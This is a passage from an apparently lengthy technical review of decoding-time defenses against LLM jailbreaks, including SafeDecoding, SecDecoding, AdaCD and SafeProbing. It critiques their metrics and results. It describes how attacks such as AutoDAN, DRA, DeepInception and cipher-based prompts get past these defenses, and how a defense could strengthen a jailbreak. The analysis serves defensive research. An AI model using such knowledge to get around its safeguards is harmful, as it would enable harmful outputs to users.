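The new score is $p_{\text{refuse}}(v) + 4.5\,\Delta P(v)$ or $p_{\text{refuse}}(v) - 4.5\,\Delta P(v)$. To choose between them, AdaCD takes the top token under the refusal prompt and finds its rank $r$ without that prompt. It adds the $\Delta P$ term only if two conditions hold. First, $1/r$ must be at least 0.9, which means the same token must rank first with and without the prompt. Second, the model's highest probability without the prompt must be at least 0.9 times its highest probability with it.

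A plainly harmful request usually meets both conditions, because the model would have refused anyway. A harmless request that looks dangerous often fails one of them, and AdaCD then lowers the refusal tokens. In the Call of Duty example, subtracting $\Delta P$ raised "Kill" to 90.3% and "Sure" to 9.7%, and lowered "I" to nearly zero.

Qi, Lyu and colleagues also tested versions that always add or always subtract. The table gives average refusal rates for Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B.

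| Setting | Harmless but dangerous-looking requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 29.5% | 99.5% |
| Always add | 48.0% | 99.9% |
| Always subtract | 14.8% | 97.5% |
| AdaCD | 19.2% | 99.6% |

The same set of tokens can change the over-refusal rate by more than 30 percentage points. The refusal rate for harmful requests changed much less, so the models must have been refusing those by a wide margin.

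None of these requests included a jailbreak, and AdaCD could make many jailbreaks more effective. Suppose "Sure" ranks first in the jailbroken model and "Sorry" second, and the refusal prompt puts "Sorry" first. Then $1/r$ is 0.5, so AdaCD lowers the probability of refusal tokens where SafeDecoding would raise it. AdaCD would add $\Delta P$ only if the jailbreak kept "Sure" first under the refusal prompt, with similar confidence. Its results on harmful requests therefore show that it can preserve refusals the model was already going to give, but don't show that it can restore refusals lost to a jailbreak.

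AdaCD works only on the first few tokens and adds 2% to 5% to the time per token. Self-CD roughly doubles it.

### Small helper models

In *SecDecoding*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model of 1 or 1.5 billion parameters to refuse, then used the difference between this expert and the original small model to guide a much larger one. They trained the expert on 36 harmful prompts with refusals written by a larger model and 18 harmless prompts with the small model's own answers. SafeDecoding's expert had no such harmless examples.

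At step $t$, the large model's logits become

$$u(v) = u_{\text{large}}(v) + \alpha_t \, [\, u_{\text{expert}}(v) - u_{\text{small}}(v) \,]$$

The strength $\alpha_t$ depends on how much the small models disagree:

$$\alpha_t = 10 \, (1 - e^{-10 d_t}) \, e^{-0.05(t-1)}$$

$d_t$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two small models' probabilities over a list of mostly refusal-related tokens, leaving out any that are very unlikely in both. At the first token, $\alpha_t$ is about 1 if $d_t$ is 0.01 and about 9.9 if $d_t$ is 0.5. The last factor halves the strength roughly every 14 tokens, so SecDecoding can keep steering well after SafeDecoding would have stopped. On a harmless request, the small models should mostly agree, so the large model's output should change little.

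$\alpha_t$ can be near 10, so if fine-tuning made "Sorry" eight times as likely relative to "Sure" in the small model, the same odds in the large model would rise by a factor of about $8^{10}$, or roughly a billion. SecDecoding can therefore produce a refusal even when the large model doesn't rank refusal tokens highly, because the increase comes from the small model's fine-tuning.

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested this on four large models. Qwen2 7B was the ordinary chat version, and the other three were uncensored versions with their safety training removed. The table shows the average attack success rate across seven jailbreak methods, including GCG, AutoDAN and DeepInception.

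| Large model | No defense | SafeDecoding | SecDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 68% | 13% | 1% |
| Qwen2 72B, uncensored | 88% | 79% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, uncensored | 63% | 3% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, uncensored | 90% | 71% | 12% |

SafeDecoding may have done poorly on the two largest models because refusal tokens ranked too low to become candidates. A badly trained expert model could also be the cause, since the method worked well on the uncensored 8-billion-parameter model and the researchers did little tuning of its settings.

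The table probably overstates how safe SecDecoding's responses were. The researchers generated only 32 tokens of each response and counted an attack as failed if those tokens included a phrase such as "I'm sorry". SecDecoding makes many of these words more likely, and a model that apologized and then complied would count as safe. SecDecoding also did less well against DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts from the internet, which succeeded between 28% and 44% of the time.

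The paper's test on GPT-3.5, a closed model that exposes only its five most likely tokens, isn't reliable evidence. The reported attack success rates are identical to those for Qwen2 7B on all five attacks, both without a defense and with SecDecoding, which suggests a copying error.

Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude that the method activates the aligned models' built-in safety features. Their results can't establish this, because the method also works on models whose safety training has been removed. They also note that the method's robustness depends on whether the small models can identify harmful prompts. The large model's own wording can also matter. When a small Llama model guided Qwen2, the two sometimes preferred different refusals, which could lower the probability of both, though the method still worked well overall.

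SecDecoding runs three models, which slowed the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 to 68% of its normal speed and the 70-billion-parameter Llama to 32%. Adding speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together, raised those speeds to 151% and 100% of normal. This comparison favors SecDecoding because the undefended models ran without speculative decoding. On a 5-point helpfulness scale, SecDecoding lowered Qwen2 7B's score from 4.38 to 4.27 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 4.37 to 4.07.

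*Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, by Wang, Zhu and Cheng, also guides a large model with a small safe one. It tracks how often the small model's tokens match those of the two models combined, and uses this match ratio to switch between favoring usefulness and favoring safety. Here too, much of the refusal can come from the small model.

### Forcing the opening

A defense can also force the response to begin with particular words instead of adjusting token probabilities. Before building SecDecoding, Wang, Liu and colleagues tried this on three models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each, using 100 jailbreak prompts from the internet. The table shows the attack success rate for each forced opening.

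| Forced opening | Qwen2 | Llama | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 53% | 85% |
| "I" | 46% | 43% | 70% |
| "As" | 51% | 43% | 83% |
| "I am" | 49% | 51% | 80% |
| "I can" | 25% | 21% | 66% |
| "I'm" | 19% | 40% | 38% |

According to the caption of the SafeDecoding figure, Vicuna would reject the request if decoding picked "I", "Sorry" or "As". In these results, Vicuna still complied with most of the jailbreaks after "I", and "As" made almost no difference. The attacks were different from the one in the figure, but a high rank for "I" or "As" doesn't mean that picking that token would lead to a refusal.

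"I can" probably reduced compliance more than "I" did because it can still become "I can't".

In *Gradient-Controlled Decoding*, Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi force a longer and less ambiguous opening, but only after a detector flags the prompt. The detector uses the model's gradients, which describe how each parameter would have to change to make a given response more likely. They use 10 safe and 10 unsafe example prompts to find the groups of parameters whose gradients are similar across unsafe prompts but different for safe ones. For a new prompt, they compute the gradients for the responses "Sure" and "Sorry" and compare each with those of the unsafe examples. If both similarities exceed their thresholds, they start the response with one or two preset refusal tokens, as in "Sorry, I can't", and the model continues from there.

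This guarantees that the response opens with "Sorry" under any sampling method, even if "Sorry" were the least likely token in the vocabulary. The gradients may contain information about whether the model distinguishes harmful prompts, but the refusal adds no further evidence because it comes entirely from outside the model.

The researchers tested Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, and report average attack success rates of 0.2% on AdvBench, 9% on XSTest's unsafe questions and 27% on harmful prompts from ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations. These rates seem to measure only the detector's performance, because each equals the share of harmful prompts it missed. Without the defense, the same models had an attack success rate of 3.5% on XSTest, and forcing extra refusals shouldn't raise that to 9%.

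The reported false positive rate of 3.3% on XSTest's safe questions has the same problem. Ordinary greedy decoding refused 57.6% of them, and the defense cannot undo a refusal the model produces on its own. A user would therefore probably see refusals on many more than 3.3% of these questions.

The gradient calculation delays the first token by about 13 to 18 milliseconds and needs extra memory. The method doesn't control anything after the forced opening, so the model can still follow "Sorry, I can't" with an answer.

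### Re-ranking the model's own candidates

*Root Defense Strategies* (RDS) relies most directly on the tokens the model already ranks highly. Zeng, Shang and colleagues (2025) first trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations for 100 harmful and 100 harmless queries. At every step of a response, RDS takes the model's top $k$ candidates, estimates the activations that would follow each one and scores those activations with the classifier. It then picks a token by that score, ignoring how the model ranked the $k$ candidates.

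Zeng and colleagues describe this as picking the least harmful candidate, but their formula picks the one with the highest "harmful" score. Their measurements suggest this could work because the classifier may respond to an internal state that leads to refusals, rather than to danger in the text being written. After a harmful query, the activations produced by refusal tokens were more similar to those of harmful queries than the activations produced by compliant tokens were.

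In tests on five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using three sets of plain harmful requests, RDS reduced the average compliance rate from 42.3% to 5.3% on Vicuna 7B and from 28.0% to 1.3% on Vicuna 13B. The other three models complied with at most 9% of requests without RDS and with none when it was used. Refusals of harmless requests didn't increase on any model.

Computing the activations for every candidate in full would roughly halve generation speed, from 41.7 to 21.3 tokens per second on Vicuna 7B. RDS avoids this by adding a small network that predicts the activations. These predictions also replace most of the normal computation, so generation runs faster than normal, at 73.2 tokens per second.

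Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that RDS can't produce a refusal if no suitable token is in the top $k$. They write that safety disclaimers often rank among the top tokens, but they cite a paper about using language models to grade chatbots. Their own result supports the claim better, since every safe response must have come from the model's own candidates.

That result is weaker evidence about refusal tokens at the start of a jailbroken response, because the main tests had no jailbreaks and RDS can intervene at any step. In one example, a model asked about the best way to steal a car began as if to answer, "The best way of stealing a car is", and then continued with "not advisable". RDS needed only one suitable token at some point in the response, and "not" often follows "is" whatever the subject.

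## How well does raising refusal tokens hold up against newer attacks and on harmless requests?

In the original tests, SafeDecoding cut the success rates of GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and DeepInception on Vicuna from at least 88% to 4% or less. Other groups have since tested it on newer models and found much weaker protection, even against some of the same attacks. Its effect on harmless requests varies by model.

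### Later tests of SafeDecoding

In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied seven jailbreak attacks to the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. They tested Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and used the classifier Llama Guard 3 to judge whether each response was safe. SafeDecoding raised the average defense success rate from 12.3% to 19.3% on Mistral, but only from 31.0% to 32.7% on Qwen.

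The small overall change on Qwen reflects modest gains on most attacks and a large loss on one that fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying. SafeDecoding lowered Qwen's rate of safe responses to that attack from 93.8% to 67.5%. Over the other six attacks, the average rate rose from 20.5% to 26.9%.

SafeDecoding's formula can cause harmful answers, even though the method is meant to raise refusal tokens. With the default settings, which Zhao and colleagues used, a token's score is three times its probability in the expert minus twice its probability in the original model. Suppose the original model gives "I" a probability of 0.95 and "Sure" 0.03, while the expert gives them 0.60 and 0.30. Either model alone would start with "I" and probably refuse. But "I" scores 3 × 0.60 − 2 × 0.95 = −0.10 and "Sure" scores 3 × 0.30 − 2 × 0.03 = 0.84, so the response starts with "Sure". This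 can happen when the expert gives refusal tokens a lower probability than the original model does. Zhao and colleagues don't report the token probabilities, so it is unknown whether this happened on Qwen.

Two things may also have made SafeDecoding do worse in this test than in the original one. Its developers hadn't released experts for Qwen or Mistral, so Zhao and colleagues trained their own using the published scripts. They also had little reason to tune SafeDecoding, because they were comparing it with their own defense, SafeProbing, which scored above 95% on both models.

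Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) got better results with SafeDecoding in a survey of jailbreak attacks and defenses for AI agents. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on nine attacks, using 50 AdvBench requests for each. GPT-5-mini judged whether the responses gave meaningful help with the harmful request, and the researchers checked its verdicts by hand. SafeDecoding cut the average attack success rate from 34.0% to 17.6%, ranking twelfth among the survey's 16 defenses.

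Several attacks appear in more than one of these studies. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded without and with SafeDecoding.

| Model | Study | AutoDAN | PAIR | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | Xu and colleagues | 88 → 0 | 88 → 4 | 100 → 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mia and colleagues | 76 → 28 | 22 → 16 | 42 → 44 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Zhao and colleagues | 86 → 81 | 51 → 40 | not tested |
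| Mistral 7B | Zhao and colleagues | 88.5 → 83.5 | 67 → 61 | not tested |

SafeDecoding also did worse against these older attacks, so new attacks can't be the whole explanation. The comparison is rough because the studies used different judges and different prompts, as AutoDAN and PAIR generate new prompts each time they run.

Long and colleagues tested SafeDecoding on LLaVA-1.5, a model that takes images as well as text. On MM-SafetyBench, where the harmful words appear only in the image, SafeDecoding raised the defense success rate from 6% to 8% for the 7-billion-parameter version and from 10% to 12% for the 13-billion-parameter version. On MOSSBench, whose harmful requests are more obvious, it raised the rate from 14% to 31% for the smaller version and from 30% to 42% for the larger one.

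### Counting refusals by their wording

The judge is a plausible cause of the gap between the original results and the later ones. Xu and colleagues counted an attack as failed if any phrase from a fixed list appeared anywhere in the response. The list includes "Sorry", "I cannot", "As an" and "I apologize".

Several of these phrases are only one or two tokens long, and SafeDecoding controls the first two tokens, so it can meet the test for a refusal before the original model has written anything on its own. The attack then counts as a failure even if the response reads "Sorry for the delay, here are the steps". The expert also learned from the original model's own refusals, which are full of such phrases.

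The list can also misjudge responses from an undefended model. A role-play answer that begins "As an experienced burglar" would count as a refusal, which makes the attack look less successful than it was. A harmless response that contains no listed phrase, on the other hand, counts as a successful attack. One of the rival defenses in the original paper splits the words of the prompt into smaller tokens. With that defense on Llama 2, DeepInception succeeded 40% of the time by the phrase list, but the average harm score from GPT-4 was only 1.16 on a scale from 1 to 5. If GPT-4 gave whole-number scores, at most 16% of the responses scored above 1, so more than half of the "successful" attacks must have produced harmless text.

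This error can be very large. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of judging eight attacks on three open models. For attacks that translate the request into a language with little training data, the average success rate was 96.0% by keyword matching but 2.7% according to a language model that followed a detailed scoring guide. This is probably because keyword matching looks for English refusal phrases, so it counts refusals in other languages and confused, useless answers as successes.

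This criticism only partly applies to the original results, because they include a GPT-4 harm score that doesn't depend on particular phrases. On Vicuna, SafeDecoding lowered the average score from 4.92 to 1.08 for AutoDAN and from 3.62 to 1.08 for DeepInception. If scores are whole numbers, an average of 1.08 means at most 8% of responses scored above 1, so most of the refusals on Vicuna must have been real. The judging problem matters more for Guanaco and Dolphin, where some harm scores stayed high or rose.

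In the later tests, Long and colleagues also used refusal keywords, which should have favored SafeDecoding, and still found small gains. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score some of the Qwen responses as a check on Llama Guard. For three attacks, the average harm score was 4.75 without a defense and 4.40 with SafeDecoding, so the improvement was also small with a second judge. Different judging can explain part of the gap on some models, but not why SafeDecoding worked so well on Vicuna and so poorly on Qwen.

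Even a good judge can miss failures if it scores only one response per prompt. Nguyen and colleagues found that repeated sampling can produce unsafe answers to prompts the model initially refused. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of DeepInception and an attack that rewrites the request.

A model may also refuse a disguised request because it can't read it. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) tested open models on harmful and harmless requests in the same encodings. The models refused nearly everything, harmful or not, in two encodings that they couldn't decode at all. One of SafeDecoding's best results in the survey was against an attack that encrypts the request, where the success rate fell from 40% to 0%. Fourteen of the 16 defenses reached 0% on that attack. Without harmless requests in the same cipher, it is hard to know whether the defenses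 made the model better at spotting harm or just more likely to reject strange text.

### Why was the protection weaker?

One possible explanation is that disguised requests leave refusal tokens ranked too low at the start of the response for SafeDecoding to choose them.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give indirect support for this in *TrajGuard*. They measured how close a model's internal activations were to those for harmful and for harmless instructions. At the end of a jailbreak prompt, the activations often overlapped with the harmless ones, and they moved towards the harmful ones only as the model wrote its answer. This happened almost immediately in Vicuna 7B but took more than 37 tokens in Llama 2 7B. If refusal tokens follow a similar pattern, SafeDecoding often stops before the signal it needs has appeared. But the study measured activations, not token ranks, and the activations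 could move towards the harmful ones simply because of the subject of the text being written.

*Recoverable but Unused* (2026) tested the effect of disguise more directly, using requests rewritten in unusual characters. Asking the model to decode the text before answering raised the refusal rate in 11 of 15 tests. In the best case, this closed 79% of the gap in refusal rates between the disguised request and the plain one. Decoding helped more when it was accurate. The models could therefore often work out the meaning but didn't fully use it when responding normally.

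Long and colleagues' results on images fit this well. Another of their defenses has the model describe the image, including any text in it, and adds the description to the request. On MM-SafetyBench, this method and SafeDecoding each reached a defense success rate of only 12% on the larger LLaVA model, but together they reached 33%. On MOSSBench, where there was less harmful content to uncover, the combination scored 40%, slightly below the 42% for SafeDecoding alone. The smaller model improved with the combination on both benchmarks. SafeDecoding seems to work better once the harmful content is explicit.

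A second possibility is that SafeDecoding starts a refusal but the model then goes on to comply, as sometimes happened in the original tests. This is rare when the model produces the refusal without a defense. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), fewer than 0.6% of responses that opened with a refusal turned out to be harmful. A refusal forced by a defense may well be less stable, because the jailbroken model was about to comply.

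With SafeDecoding, about 90% of LLaVA's responses on MM-SafetyBench contained no refusal phrase. Long and colleagues identified refusals by looking for these phrases, so a response that apologized and then complied would have counted as a success for the defense. The LLaVA results therefore can't be due mainly to refusals that the model started and then abandoned.

Some harmful responses from Qwen, Mistral and Llama 3.1 may have begun with a refusal and then complied. Zhao et al. and Mia et al. report whether responses were harmful, but not how they began. Counting the harmful responses that open with a refusal would settle this.

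Wang and colleagues designed *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* partly so that a model could recover after a harmful start. This would help when a model starts to refuse but then complies, and when a request's danger becomes clear only as the answer develops.

The third explanation is that the expert itself doesn't refuse the new prompts. Vicuna's expert generalized well from plain requests to jailbreaks, but other models' experts may not.

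The best evidence that the expert was weak comes from requests with no jailbreak. On AdvBench's plain requests, SafeDecoding raised Mistral's defense success rate only from 44.4% to 63.3%. These requests were not disguised, so an expert trained to refuse should have refused nearly all of them. Putting an example refusal in the prompt raised the rate to 100%, which shows that Mistral was able to refuse them.

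Mistral's weak safety training may have left its expert with too few training examples. The expert trains only on explicit refusals, so if Mistral refused about 44% of the training queries too, only about 32 of the 72 possible examples would remain. Xu and colleagues had a similar difficulty with Dolphin.

On the larger LLaVA model, an expert-style model fine-tuned on safety data reached only 13% on MM-SafetyBench alone, so SafeDecoding's 12% is unsurprising. On the smaller one, the fine-tuned model reached 20% but SafeDecoding only 8%, so combining it with the original model lost some refusals. The original model may have ranked the refusal tokens too low, or the fine-tuned model may have refused later in its response, after SafeDecoding would have stopped using it. The second explanation is plausible because the fine-tuned model's training data emphasized discussions of safety more than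 outright refusals.

For the other models, the published results don't show whether the problem is a weak expert or low-ranking refusal tokens. Two tests could help distinguish these causes without new attacks or new models. Running each expert alone on the same prompts would show how often it refuses. Recording how far down the two lists SafeDecoding had to search, and whether any refusal token was among the candidates, would show how often the original model ranked refusal tokens too low to be included.

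None of this covers an attacker who designs prompts to defeat SafeDecoding. Xu and colleagues expect such attacks and suggest making them harder by randomizing some of the method's settings.

### Harmless requests and speed

As in the original paper, Zhao and colleagues found that SafeDecoding only slightly reduced performance on general instructions. The average score on a 5-point scale fell by 0.03 on both Qwen and Mistral. On math word problems, accuracy rose from 81% to 87% on Qwen but fell from 49% to 42% on Mistral.

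Mia and colleagues measured over-refusal on the 250 safe questions in XSTest, counting both partial and full refusals. On Llama 3.1 8B, SafeDecoding lowered the over-refusal rate from 8.0% to 6.4%, or from 20 questions to 16. The model also answered more of XSTest's 200 harmful questions, and the attack success rate rose from 2.5% to 4.5%. Both changes are the opposite of what one would expect from a method that raises refusal tokens, but each amounts to about four questions and could be chance.

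SafeDecoding ranks twelfth, but this low rate of over-refusal makes it look better than its rank. The table compares SafeDecoding with some of the other defenses on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Defense | Average attack success | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 8.0% |
| SafeDecoding | 17.6% | 6.4% |
| Self-Eval, which has the model check its own answer | 17.8% | 5.2% |
| Aligner, which rewrites unsafe answers | 4.2% | 16.4% |
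| Self-Reminder, which adds safety instructions to the prompt | 6.4% | 22.0% |
| JBShield, which changes internal activations | 3.6% | 87.6% |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 100% |

Most defenses that stopped more attacks than SafeDecoding also refused many more harmless questions. Prompt Guard, for example, stopped every attack by rejecting every request. SafeProbing was an exception, with the same over-refusal rate as SafeDecoding and an average attack success rate of 5.1%.

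The results were much worse on Qwen3.5-4B, a smaller and newer model that reasons before it answers. SafeDecoding raised the model's over-refusal rate from 2.4% to 15.6% and lowered its overall usefulness score from 76% to 57%. It didn't make the model safer on XSTest's harmful questions, where the attack success rate went from 3.7% to 4.2%.

The token counts suggest why. Qwen3.5-4B used an average of 1,020 reasoning tokens per request without a defense and 11 with SafeDecoding. An expert trained on short refusals may have learned to skip reasoning, and changing just the first two tokens could then make the original model skip it too. The researchers' setup may also have turned reasoning off when SafeDecoding was in use. Either way, the test probably compares a reasoning model with one that barely reasons, so it can't isolate the effect of raising refusal tokens.

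SafeDecoding's timing on Qwen3.5-4B is also misleading, because the model wrote about a quarter as many tokens with it. The average response time fell from 72 to 32 seconds, which helped SafeDecoding rank first when the survey combined usefulness with efficiency. On Llama 3.1, where the token counts were similar, the total time rose by 7%, from 13.6 to 14.6 seconds. More than half of that total is the time a separate model took to choose tools. The time for the final response alone rose by 26%, from 4.3 to 5.4 seconds. The original paper reported an increase of 3% to 7% per token.

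Long and colleagues used their classification-based refusal score to test whether defenses help a model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones or just make it refuse more often overall. On the larger LLaVA model, fine-tuning and decoding methods, the group that includes SafeDecoding, raised the score for both kinds of request without necessarily widening the gap between them.

SafeDecoding alone reduced the share of MOSSBench's harmless requests, which are chosen to look dangerous, that got an answer by only 3 percentage points on both LLaVA models. When the researchers strengthened the defense by adding safety instructions to the prompt, the larger model's defense success rate rose from 42% to 63%, but the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 93% to 79%.

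## Do warnings stay likely in the middle of a harmful answer?

SafeDecoding steers only the first two tokens of a response, and a jailbroken model may write hundreds more. SafeProbing, a defense developed by Zhao and colleagues, looks for a warning in that later text. They got the idea from finished answers in which a model gives clearly harmful instructions and then adds a disclaimer. They infer that a jailbroken model keeps some awareness of safety throughout its answer, and that its tendency to continue fluently usually hides this awareness.

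A disclaimer at the end of an answer shows only that a warning became likely there. SafeProbing tests many points throughout the answer to find out whether warnings are also likely in the middle.

### The disclaimer loss

At each of these checkpoints, the software copies the response so far, adds the words "Note that this is" and reads off the probabilities that the model gives to "illegal and unethical" as the next words. The real response then continues without the added text. The result is the disclaimer loss, the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the warning phrase:

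$$L = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(d_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_t, s, d_1, \dots, d_{i-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_t$ are the response tokens so far, $s$ is "Note that this is", and $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are the tokens of "illegal and unethical". A low loss means that "illegal and unethical" is likely to follow $s$.

A loss of $L$ corresponds to an average (geometric mean) probability of $e^{-L}$ per token. A loss of 2.0 gives about 0.14, and a loss of 0.07 gives about 0.93.

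Different token probabilities can produce the same average loss. If the phrase consists of three tokens, a loss of 2.0 could mean that each had a probability of about 14%, or that "illegal" had 0.25% and the other two were certain to follow. Either way, the whole phrase has a probability of about 0.25%. At a loss of 0.07, it has a probability of about 81%.

SafeProbing checks a random 20% of the tokens as the model writes them. If the warning's loss falls below 2.0 at any checkpoint, SafeProbing stops the response and returns a fixed refusal. This means it can stop a response even when the warning is quite unlikely, as long as the warning is more likely than it usually is after harmless text.

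### How the loss changes within an answer

One of Zhao and colleagues' examples is a jailbreak prompt for a detailed guide to identity theft, with the stated purpose of developing preventive measures. The model complies. The table gives the disclaimer loss at five points in its answer.

| Point in the answer | Disclaimer loss | Average probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| End of the introduction | 4.37 | 0.013 |
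| Harmful passage 1 | 0.161 | 0.85 |
| Harmful passage 2 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Harmful passage 3 | 0.23 | 0.79 |
| End of the conclusion | 5.29 | 0.005 |

The warning is very likely in the harmful passages and unlikely before and after them. At the conclusion, the model still has all of the harmful text in its context, but the warning's loss is higher than at the introduction. The likely reason is that "this" in "Note that this is" would refer to the conclusion's discussion of how people can protect themselves, and it would be odd to call that illegal. The loss seems to depend mostly on whether the warning fits the last sentence or two.

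The second example is a request for a hacking tutorial, hidden in a table that the model has to fill in. The loss is 8.63 after the model's opening sentence and 4.14 after the table's title, which names the harmful subject. It falls to 1.85 after the first step and to between 0.37 and 0.62 in later steps. In the last row, the model advises including a disclaimer about the law and ethics, and the loss then rises to 5.91. The test phrase became unlikely just after the model had brought up warnings by itself, perhaps because another warning would have been repetitive, so a high disclaimer loss doesn't always mean that warnings are far from the model's likely output.

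For comparison, the losses in two harmless answers, to a math word problem and a question about acne, range from 7.92 to 10.01. Even the introduction and conclusion of the identity theft guide have losses well below that range. The harmful passages could be lowering these losses, but the subject alone might explain the difference. An article about how to avoid identity theft would have been a better comparison than a math problem.

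In the full defense, the original model writes the answer and a fine-tuned copy computes the loss. Zhao and colleagues don't say which of the two produced the numbers in these examples. This is another reason to be careful with them, because the fine-tuned copy has learned to expect the warning after harmful text.

### What the untrained models could detect

The results without fine-tuning are better evidence about what was already in the models. Zhao and colleagues tested the original Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B chat models on three attacks. AutoDAN-Turbo builds up a library of attack strategies, DRA disguises the harmful request and gets the model to reconstruct it, and ReNeLLM rewrites the request and puts it inside another task, such as completing a table. With no defense, the average defense success rate was 17.6% for Qwen and 10.5% for Mistral. The next table shows the rate with SafeProbing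 at different thresholds, along with how many of XSTest's 250 safe questions SafeProbing refused.

| Threshold | Qwen: defense success | Qwen: over-refusals | Mistral: defense success | Mistral: over-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 75.1% | 10 | 69.5% | 2 |
| 1.5 | 84.7% | 15 | 80.4% | 4 |
| 2.0 | 90.3% | 23 | 87.4% | 17 |
| 2.5 | 93.1% | 38 | 93.1% | 51 |

At the default threshold of 2.0, Qwen reached 90.3% with 23 over-refusals. Some of the answers were safe anyway, so the loss caught a slightly smaller share of the unsafe ones, about 88%. For Mistral, it caught about 86%.

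More surprisingly, Mistral's disclaimer loss separated harmful from harmless text almost as well as Qwen's did, even though Mistral has weak safety training. The signal therefore doesn't seem to depend on a strong tendency to refuse.

Warnings may stay likely even without safety training. Web pages that describe crimes often mention that the acts are illegal, and a model trained only to predict text would learn this pattern. Zhao and colleagues didn't test a base model, but *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025) tests a similar defense on one. Every 32 tokens, the defense has the model assess whether the text so far is harmful. The chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B separated harmful from harmless text sharply, and the base version of Llama 3.1 8B still did reasonably well.

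SafeProbing worked less well on other models under one of the attacks. Zhao and colleagues ran the untrained version on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and GLM-4 9B with a different set of harmful requests, again with a threshold of 2.0. The defense success rate was at least 89% against AutoDAN-Turbo, ReNeLLM and a fourth attack, but 48%, 50% and 55% against DRA. These rates include answers that were safe without a defense. Of the unsafe answers under DRA, the loss caught fewer than half on each model. The cause is unclear, but a model can evidently write a whole harmful answer without this warning becoming likely enough to detect.

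### Fine-tuning and the choice of checkpoints

To strengthen the signal, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of each model on 900 labeled examples, so that the warning became more likely after harmful answers and less likely after harmless ones. The harmless examples included 100 refusals, which should weaken any link between the warning phrase and refusals.

Using the fine-tuned copy raised the average defense success rate against the same three attacks from 90.3% to 93.1% on Qwen and from 87.4% to 97.8% on Mistral. Over-refusals fell from 23 to 18 on Qwen and from 17 to 11 on Mistral. These gains are useful, but most of the protection on Qwen existed before fine-tuning.

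The choice of checkpoints made a much larger difference on Qwen. Under AutoDAN-Turbo, 26.7% of its responses were safe without a defense. Checking the loss only once, after the complete answer, raised this to just 28.8%. Checking 5% of the tokens during the answer raised it to 93.1%, and the default of 20% raised it to 96.0%. (The extra checks aren't free. On ordinary requests, they made responses take 1.12 times as long at 5% and 1.48 times as long at 20%.)

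A single check at the end may do so badly because Qwen closed both example answers with harmless remarks, where a warning no longer fitted. The same check gave 86.9% on Mistral. Mistral's answers may more often end in the middle of harmful content, although Zhao and colleagues don't report how they end.

More checkpoints also make detection easier for a less interesting reason. SafeProbing acts on the lowest loss it finds, and the more often it looks, the lower that minimum will tend to be, whatever the text. Suppose each checkpoint in a harmless answer has a 0.1% chance of falling below the threshold, independently of the others. If SafeProbing checks the answer $n$ times, the chance of at least one false alarm is

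$$1 - 0.999^n$$

A 500-token answer has 100 checkpoints at the default setting, which gives a false alarm rate of 9.5% if the checkpoints are independent. The rate would be 2.5% with 25 checkpoints and 0.1% with one. Real checkpoints aren't independent, since neighboring ones share nearly all their text, but adding more still raises the false alarm rate.

This can't explain the whole result, because harmless answers also get extra chances at a low loss. When Zhao and colleagues compared the lowest losses of harmful and harmless answers, the two groups overlapped much less than they did with a single check at the end. They found a similar gap in untrained models that accept images. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, the lowest loss averaged between 1.48 and 1.74 on three sets of image-based attacks and 3.70 on harmless inputs. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, it averaged between 0.71 and 1.70 on the attacks and 4.74 on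 harmless inputs.

These comparisons are fair only if the harmless answers are about as long as the harmful ones, because shorter answers get fewer checkpoints and so fewer chances of a false alarm. The subject also matters. XSTest includes requests such as the plot of a murder for a novel, and a harmless answer may contain a sentence that "illegal and unethical" could naturally follow. A long crime story or a detailed lesson on computer security would contain many more such sentences for SafeProbing to check than a typical XSTest answer.

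### The wording of the warning

Zhao and colleagues also tried other endings after "Note that this is", using the original Qwen2.5 7B under the AutoDAN attack. The table gives the lowest loss found during each answer, averaged over answers, and the range containing the middle 80%.

| Ending | Mean loss | Middle 80% of answers | Average probability per token, from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "illegal and unethical" | 0.58 | 0.11 to 1.41 | 0.56 |
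| "against the law" | 2.28 | 1.37 to 3.26 | 0.10 |
| "unethical and dangerous" | 2.97 | 2.02 to 3.88 | 0.05 |
| "not allowed and harmful" | 4.39 | 3.76 to 4.96 | 0.01 |

The loss depended on the wording of the ending as well as on how harmful the text was, since the four endings gave different values. "Against the law" means the same as "illegal", but with a threshold of 2.0 it would have missed more than half of these answers. "Not allowed and harmful" would have missed nearly all of them. Its mean loss was 3.81 higher than that of "illegal and unethical", which is almost as large as the 4.30 difference between the introduction and the most incriminating passage of the identity theft guide.

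Ordinary usage must be part of the explanation. People write "illegal and unethical" fairly often and "not allowed and harmful" hardly ever, so a language model should give the second phrase a lower probability after any text.

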